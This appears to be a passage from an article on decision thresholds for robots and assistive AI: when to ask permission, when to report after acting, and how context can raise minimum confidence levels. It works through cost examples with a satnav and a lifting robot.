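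If the pattern holds for robots, a robot has a reason to ask even when it has no doubt about the right action. Chow's general formula can include this reason as a cost of acting correctly without permission. Suppose a question costs 1, an error costs 100 and a correct but unapproved action costs 2 because the person resents it. The threshold is then (100 − 1)/(100 − 2), which is slightly more than 1, so the robot should always ask. Giving away a resident's old coat might be such a case, even if the robot is certain that nobody wears it.

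Some actions need only a report afterwards. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them. A message saying where the file was would probably have been enough. A robot that moves someone's keys could tell the owner where it put them. This takes less of the owner's attention than a question and lets the owner correct a mistake.

### Minimum thresholds that context can raise

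A system could estimate the cost of each action in context instead of grouping actions by type. This would use all the available information but make safety depend on the quality of the estimates. For example, suppose a wrong turn with a satnav costs 10 at most junctions but 10,000 at the 1 in 100 where it leads onto an exit ramp. Declining, which keeps the driver on the current road, costs 1. Confidence is again spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 at both kinds of junction, and the software recognises 90% of the dangerous ones.

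| Rule | Average cost per junction |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all turns (0.991) | 0.99 |
| Context only: 0.9 if the junction looks ordinary, 0.9999 if it looks dangerous | 1.00 |
| Minimum of 0.95, raised to 0.9999 if the junction looks dangerous | 0.95 |
| Context only, if the software recognised every dangerous junction | 0.90 |

Using context alone does no better here than declining at every junction. Only 1 in every 1,000 junctions is a dangerous one that the software misses. But with a threshold of 0.9, it gives a wrong instruction at 1% of those, and each wrong instruction there has a cost of 10,000, which adds 0.1 to the average cost per junction.

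The minimum of 0.95 accounts for dangerous junctions that the system fails to recognise. About 1 in 1,000 ordinary-looking junctions is dangerous, so the average cost of a wrong turn at an ordinary-looking junction is about 20, and 1 − 1/20 is 0.95. A designer should set the minimum for each type of action from the average cost of a wrong action in cases that look ordinary, including those where the system misses a danger. Better recognition would allow a lower minimum, but the operator would first have to measure how often the system misses a danger.

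Context can then raise the threshold above the minimum for that type of action, for example when a camera detects a child or a map shows a steep drop. The minimum still applies if the system underestimates a danger, and the system asks an unnecessary question if it overestimates one. An auditor can check the table of minimums without understanding how the system assesses each scene.

With Derner's CATWAY, an operator could give each type of action its own loss matrix and have the software switch to a stricter one when it detects a danger. Derner tested each matrix on all the instructions, so nobody yet knows how well switching would work.

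Minimum confidence levels can do harm if they apply when stopping is dangerous. In the table of seven types, a robot must be at least 99.9% sure before it starts to lift someone out of a chair. If its confidence drops to 95% halfway through, letting go could be the worst choice. The minimum should therefore apply only to the decision to start an action. After that, the robot should compare the expected costs of continuing, holding still and lowering the person gently, and choose the option with the lowest.
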